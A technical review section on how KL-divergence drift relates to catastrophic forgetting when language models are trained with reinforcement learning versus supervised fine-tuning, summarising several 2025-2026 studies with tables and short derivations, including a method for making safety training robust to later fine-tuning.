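A coefficient of 0.05 still allows the policy to drift far from the reference. If rewards under the reference follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the penalty counts the total drift of each response, the optimal policy is 200 nats from the reference. OpenAI's summarisation policy was already writing absurd summaries at 250 nats. A developer who uses this coefficient therefore has to monitor the drift and read what the policy writes.

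## From 2025: whether distance from the starting model predicts forgetting

Setting β to zero also removes any protection the KL penalty offered against forgetting. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this matters little, because models tend to forget less under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning, even without a penalty. The studies disagree about why, and about whether drift from the starting model predicts how much a model forgets.

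### Learning the same task in two ways

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, separately on three new tasks: mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can in a simulation. On each task they compared SFT with reinforcement learning that used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. For SFT, they collected correct worked answers from stronger models (DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry).

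Forgetting meant a lower score on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and a programming test. For the robot model, it meant getting worse at opening and closing drawers.

Comparing how much each method forgot would be unfair if one had learned more of the new task. The researchers therefore trained dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, and plotted each model's score on the new task against its score on the old ones. For each method, they fitted a curve to only the runs within two points of the best trade-off. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old scores almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them, most steeply in mathematics. Using a larger model did not prevent this, as SFT on chemistry reached high accuracy at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters only with a substantial drop in scores on the old benchmarks.

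### Where the figure of 0.96 comes from

Shenfeld and colleagues needed far more training runs to find out what predicts forgetting than were practical with language models, so they used a small three-layer image classifier. They first trained it on two tasks, with 500 images each. One was to tell whether a handwritten digit is even or odd, and the other was to identify the kind of clothing in a picture. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct, so the digit task had many perfect solutions. They then trained the classifier further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at clothing. They had about 500 results per method, including those from versions saved partway through training.

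When the researchers plotted forgetting against KL(start ‖ trained), measured on the digit images, the results for SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). For the language models, a quadratic fit had an R² of 0.71. The researchers attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL divergence and accuracy.

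Other measures of change did worse on the digit task:

| What changed | R² |
|---|---|
| Outputs, KL(start ‖ trained) | 0.96 |
| Outputs, KL(trained ‖ start) | 0.93 |
| Outputs, total variation | 0.80 |
| Weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

The best predictor is KL(start ‖ trained), which reverses the order used in the RLHF penalty. It becomes large when the trained model has almost stopped giving answers that the starting model often gave. Those answers may be wrong, so a large value doesn't necessarily indicate forgetting. Suppose the starting model solves a problem 10% of the time and training has raised this to 99%. If further training raises it to 99.99%, KL(trained ‖ start) barely changes, from 2.2 to 2.3 nats, while KL(start ‖ trained) roughly doubles, from 3.8 to 8.0. The usual order also predicted forgetting almost as well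 in the experiment, so developers have little reason to reverse their penalty.

### Why a model's own answers keep it close

Suppose that, for an even digit, the starting network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 16% and each odd label 4%. Here are two ways to reach 99% accuracy:

| Trained network | KL(start ‖ trained) | KL(trained ‖ start) |
|---|---|---|
| Divides 99% equally among the even labels | 0.43 | 0.18 |
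| Gives 99% to the label "0" | 3.6 | 1.8 |

Both solutions get the same reward. Reinforcement learning samples labels from the network and makes the correct ones more likely, so it tends towards the first solution. In one of the paper's SFT versions, every even digit was labelled "0", which leads to the second solution. Shenfeld and colleagues describe on-policy updates as nudging the model towards a nearby reweighted version of itself, and SFT as pulling it towards an outside distribution that may be far away.

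A short proof supports this. Let p be the model's current distribution and S the set of correct responses. For any distribution q that always answers correctly,

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p restricted to S) − log p(S).

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the closest such distribution is p with its wrong answers removed. In the digit example, it is 0.22 nats from p. With a 0-or-1 reward, each step of reinforcement learning moves the policy towards this filtered version of itself. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the process ends at the always-correct policy closest to the starting one.

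Neural networks don't generally meet those conditions, as the paper acknowledges. The theorem also concerns KL(trained ‖ start), although KL(start ‖ trained) predicted forgetting better. It applies only to rewards with two values, so it doesn't cover InstructGPT, which got worse at reading comprehension during on-policy training with a learned reward model.

Two further experiments support the idea that the final distribution matters more than the algorithm. In the first, the researchers calculated the correct labelling closest to the starting network and used it for SFT. The resulting network forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. In the second, SFT on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting.

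Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in another way too, because it makes bad responses less likely as well as good ones more likely. To separate the two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on chemistry:

| | Good responses only | Good and bad responses |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the current policy | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| Written by other models | SFT | SimPO |

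The two on-policy methods performed similarly, and both reached higher accuracy with less drift and less forgetting than the other two. Learning from bad responses made little difference. This suggests that the advantage came from on-policy data, at least on this task.

### What the explicit penalty added

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on following instructions, on MMLU's exam questions or on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They then averaged the change on the other two tasks, a mathematics test and two safety tests. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points:

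| Trained on | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Exam questions | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Number puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative loss is an improvement. GRPO used a KL coefficient of 0.05 in these runs. When Chen and colleagues set it to zero, gains and losses stayed much the same for every model and task, except for Llama models trained on instructions. The KL penalty therefore can't be the main reason GRPO forgets so little. Comparing responses in groups can't be the main reason either, since plain REINFORCE doesn't do this and also forgot little, though it gained only 7.5 points on the puzzles.

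They also tested how recent the model's own answers need to be. In one version of SFT, the initial model wrote up to five correct answers per prompt, and training used that fixed set throughout. This caused heavy forgetting. When the current model wrote a new set at the start of each epoch, forgetting was mild or absent, and accuracy matched or exceeded that of ordinary SFT. Generating answers once per epoch takes much less computation than generating them at every step.

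The result for the fixed set appears to conflict with *RL's Razor*. By the proof above, a model's own correct answers come from exactly the closest correct distribution, so training on them should cause little forgetting. A likely explanation is that five answers are a poor sample of that distribution. Training on them repeatedly makes those particular sentences far more probable than they were and moves the policy past the closest correct distribution, which fresh answers would correct.

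The measured drift of the small Qwen model is partly consistent with this:

| Qwen 2.5 1.5B trained on | Method | KL(start ‖ trained) | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | SFT, own answers collected once | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Exam questions | SFT, a larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Exam questions | GRPO | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Number puzzles | SFT, own answers collected once | 896 | 19.5 |
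| Number puzzles | SFT, a larger model's answers | 847 | 29.5 |
| Number puzzles | GRPO | 35 | 0.9 |

Within each task, GRPO drifted least and forgot least. But GRPO on puzzles drifted more than ten times as far as the first method did on exam questions, yet it lost less than a point while the first method lost 14. Across all models, methods and tasks, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between drift and forgetting, so a straight line would account for only about 27% of the variation. Their figures for two small models on three tasks allow six comparisons between the two kinds of SFT, and in four of them the version that drifted more forgot less. In these experiments, drift separates reinforcement learning from SFT but does little to predict which kind of SFT will cause more forgetting.

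### Old and new behaviour as two peaks

SFT reduces KL(target ‖ policy), while KL-regularised reinforcement learning reduces KL(policy ‖ target). Lambert explains that the main difference is which distribution supplies the samples. Reinforcement learning's advantage is surprising because KL(target ‖ policy) penalizes a policy for missing anything in the target, so one might expect SFT to keep old behaviour better.

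Chen and colleagues tested that expectation with one bell curve for old behaviour and another for new. When the policy was a single curve that had to cover both, the SFT objective caused slightly less forgetting than the reinforcement learning objective. By the time the policy overlapped 90% more with the new curve, its overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.64 under SFT and 0.70 under reinforcement learning. When the policy had two peaks, its overlap with the old curve fell by 0.12 under SFT and hardly at all under reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning moved one peak and left the other in place. Reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was very far from anything the policy already did.

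Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analysed this two-peak model mathematically. Let b be the share of probability that the policy gives to old behaviour. If the two peaks don't overlap and SFT uses only new examples, its loss contains the term

log( 1 / (1 − b) ),

which is 0.69 when b is a half, 0.11 when b is a tenth, and zero when b is zero. The best policy under this loss abandons the old behaviour completely, even if it already had a perfect model of it. For reinforcement learning towards a target that gives old behaviour a share a, the corresponding term is

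b log(b/a) + (1 − b) log( (1 − b)/(1 − a) ),

which reaches its minimum at b = a, so the policy keeps the old behaviour.

However, the two objectives also have different targets, because only the reinforcement learning target includes old behaviour. If a fifth of the SFT examples were old ones, the best policy under SFT would keep a fifth of its probability on old behaviour. The theorem therefore supports including old behaviour in the target as much as it supports either order of the KL divergence. In RLHF, the reference model puts old behaviour in the target, since the best policy is a reweighted version of the reference. The same paper shows that TTT-Discover, a recent method, can lose the old peak if its KL anchor is too weak.

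Small batches can cause forgetting even when the target is right. If old behaviour makes up 1% of what the policy writes, a batch of 64 responses has about a 53% chance of containing none of it. Drawing 5% of each batch from old examples lowers that chance to about 2%, and the algorithm can reweight the responses so that the objective stays the same.

In this model, old and new behaviour are competing answers to the same prompt. A language model's old tasks usually involve different prompts, so the two needn't compete for probability. The risk of forgetting then comes from shared weights, which the analysis leaves out.

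### Five tasks in succession

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that earlier tests understated how much models forget during reinforcement learning. Many of those tests used old datasets that the models may have seen in pretraining, which could make the tested skills harder to lose. Luo and colleagues instead chose five image-based tasks published in 2025, covering medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which handle both images and text, on these tasks one after another.

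The table gives average accuracy just after the model had trained on each task, and then at the end of the whole sequence:

| Method | 2B model: just after | 2B model: at the end | 4B model: just after | 4B model: at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.5 | 35.3 | 62.8 | 40.3 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 55.9 | 44.3 | 59.3 | 48.5 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 48.8 | 42.3 | 58.7 | 52.2 |
| GSPO | 64.7 | 49.9 | 70.1 | 55.9 |
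| CPO, the paper's method | 65.3 | 53.8 | 69.7 | 67.3 |

In this setting, the 4-billion-parameter model lost 11 points with GRPO and 14 with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that compares the probabilities of whole responses. It lost over 22 with SFT. The result contradicts the claim that reinforcement learning doesn't cause forgetting, but agrees with the claim that it causes less than SFT.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty fails to reduce forgetting and only makes new tasks harder to learn. But in their results, the penalty reduced the drop in score from about 11 points to 6.5 in both models. The smaller model learned so much less with the penalty that it still finished with a lower score than without it, but the larger one finished nearly four points higher.

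They blame a limit that InstructGPT's penalty also had, since GRPO measures drift only on the current task's prompts. For an earlier task they prove that

change in average reward ≤ B × √(K / 2),

where B is the range of possible rewards and K is KL(earlier policy ‖ current policy) over whole responses to that task's prompts. With rewards from 0 to 1, a drift of 0.02 nats can cost at most 10 points of accuracy and 0.5 nats at most 50. From 2 nats upwards the bound says nothing, because accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points.

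Measuring K requires the old prompts, which developers may no longer have. CPO (continual policy optimisation) instead marks the weights that moved most during each task, on the assumption that the task depends on them, and penalises further changes to them in later tasks. This limited the larger model's drop to 2.4 points, while protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights barely helped. The 2-billion-parameter model still lost 11.5 points with CPO, about as many as with GRPO.

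### A larger drift with less forgetting

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found a case where the model that drifted further from the starting model forgot less. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, then trained the resulting SFT model further with reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty. On tests of older abilities, the reinforcement learning model had a larger KL divergence from the original model than the SFT model did, but it kept more of those abilities.

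The researchers looked for an explanation inside the network. They identified 297 attention heads, which are components that carry information between tokens, that the original model used for science questions. The SFT model still used about 52% of these heads, and the model trained with reinforcement learning used about 68%. They suggest that reinforcement learning can change what a model writes while preserving most of its internal mechanisms.

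The study covers one model and one training task, and it leaves out the parts of the network between attention layers. The model also learned the new task more slowly with reinforcement learning, so some of the method's advantage may come from the model having learned less. The overlap in attention heads doesn't prove that keeping those heads caused the better retention.

### Which prompts, which order and which start

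The four studies of drift seem to contradict one another, but they measured different things:

| Study | Drift measured from | Prompts | Did more drift go with more forgetting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | The model that both methods started from | New task | Yes, closely |
| Chen and colleagues | The model that both methods started from | New task | Moderately, but not reliably between kinds of SFT |
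| Luo and colleagues | The policy at the end of each earlier task | Earlier tasks | Yes, when comparing GSPO with CPO |
| Rojas Nunez and colleagues | The original model, though reinforcement learning began from the SFT model | Older abilities | No |

All four put the earlier model first in the KL divergence, so the order can't explain the disagreement. Luo and colleagues' bound also holds with the current policy first, because their proof uses total variation, which is the same in both directions.

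The choice of prompts matters much more. Take a model with only two weights, a and b. On chemistry prompts, its log-odds of answering correctly are a + b, and on French prompts they are a. Training on chemistry changes the weights as follows:

| | a | b | Chemistry accuracy | French accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| After | −2 | 4 | 88% | 12% |

On chemistry prompts, the two versions give identical answers, so the drift is zero in either order, and a KL penalty on those prompts would be zero at any β. On French prompts, the drift is 1.5 nats. The bound allows a loss of up to 87 points at that drift, and the actual loss is 76. Ordinary training would be unlikely to make this exact exchange, since the exchange brings no gain on chemistry, but the penalty would not prevent it.

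Drift on new prompts can still predict forgetting when comparing runs that share the same training prompts and starting weights. A run that changes the answers to those prompts more will usually disturb the shared weights more. Shenfeld and colleagues saw this in single updates to the digit network, where steps with a larger KL tended to point more directly towards worse performance on clothing. The relation is only a statistical tendency, and the size of the disturbance depends on the task. That would explain why it held well within one digit task and much less well across Chen and colleagues' three tasks.

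The choice of prompts doesn't explain the result of Rojas Nunez and colleagues, because they measured drift on the old abilities themselves. But drift on those abilities only sets an upper limit on the damage, since a model can change its wording without getting any answer wrong. Their reinforcement learning run also started from the SFT model, so its drift from the original model includes whatever SFT had already changed. The result is still evidence against ranking two models by the size of their drift, even when it is measured on the right prompts.

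### Training a model to withstand later fine-tuning

Models can also forget what RLHF taught them. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, used GRPO to safety-train four Qwen2.5 models (3 to 32 billion parameters) and one Mistral model. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems and plotted reward-model scores for safety and helpfulness against drift from the safety-trained model. Both scores fell as the drift grew, though less in larger models. At about 0.3 nats per token, or about 60 nats over a 200-token answer, helpfulness nearly collapsed.

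Their method, FRPO (fine-tuning robust policy optimisation), changes the earlier stage. Ordinary RLHF maximises the policy's own average reward. FRPO maximises the lowest average reward among all policies within a given KL divergence of it, as a stand-in for whatever a later developer might do. It still subtracts the usual penalty for distance from the reference model. The worst nearby policy has a familiar formula, with the sign of the reward reversed:

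π_worst(y) ∝ π(y) exp( −r(y)/λ ),

where a smaller λ allows for larger changes. In place of the average reward, the training objective then has

−λ log( average of exp(−r/λ) ),

which gives extra weight to the policy's worst responses. Suppose policy A always earns a reward of 0.8, while policy B earns 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. B has the higher average, 0.9. At λ = 0.2, however, A still scores 0.8 and B only 0.45, because a policy just 2 nats from B would fail 94% of the time.

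In the safety experiments, FRPO models refused more harmful requests than GRPO models after later fine-tuning on mathematics or general instructions. They learned the mathematics about as well, so learning less doesn't explain their higher refusal rate. Across 48 fine-tuning settings for the Mistral models, the FRPO version generally kept a higher safety score than the GRPO version at similar drift. The damage from fine-tuning therefore depends on how the starting model was trained, as well as on how far the model drifts from it.

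FRPO also reduced forgetting in mathematics. After reinforcement learning with either GRPO or FRPO, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 73% of the problems in a test set. Fine-tuning on code then lowered this to 42% for the GRPO version and 64.5% for the FRPO version with λ = 2, while both improved almost equally at programming. The best λ was ten times as large as in the safety experiments, because rewards varied about ten times as much.

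Sabbaghi and colleagues also tried a lower β in FRPO's first stage, which let the policy move farther from its own reference model. The resulting policies kept more of their reward under later fine-tuning, so a strong penalty in one stage of training can make a model lose more of its reward in the next.
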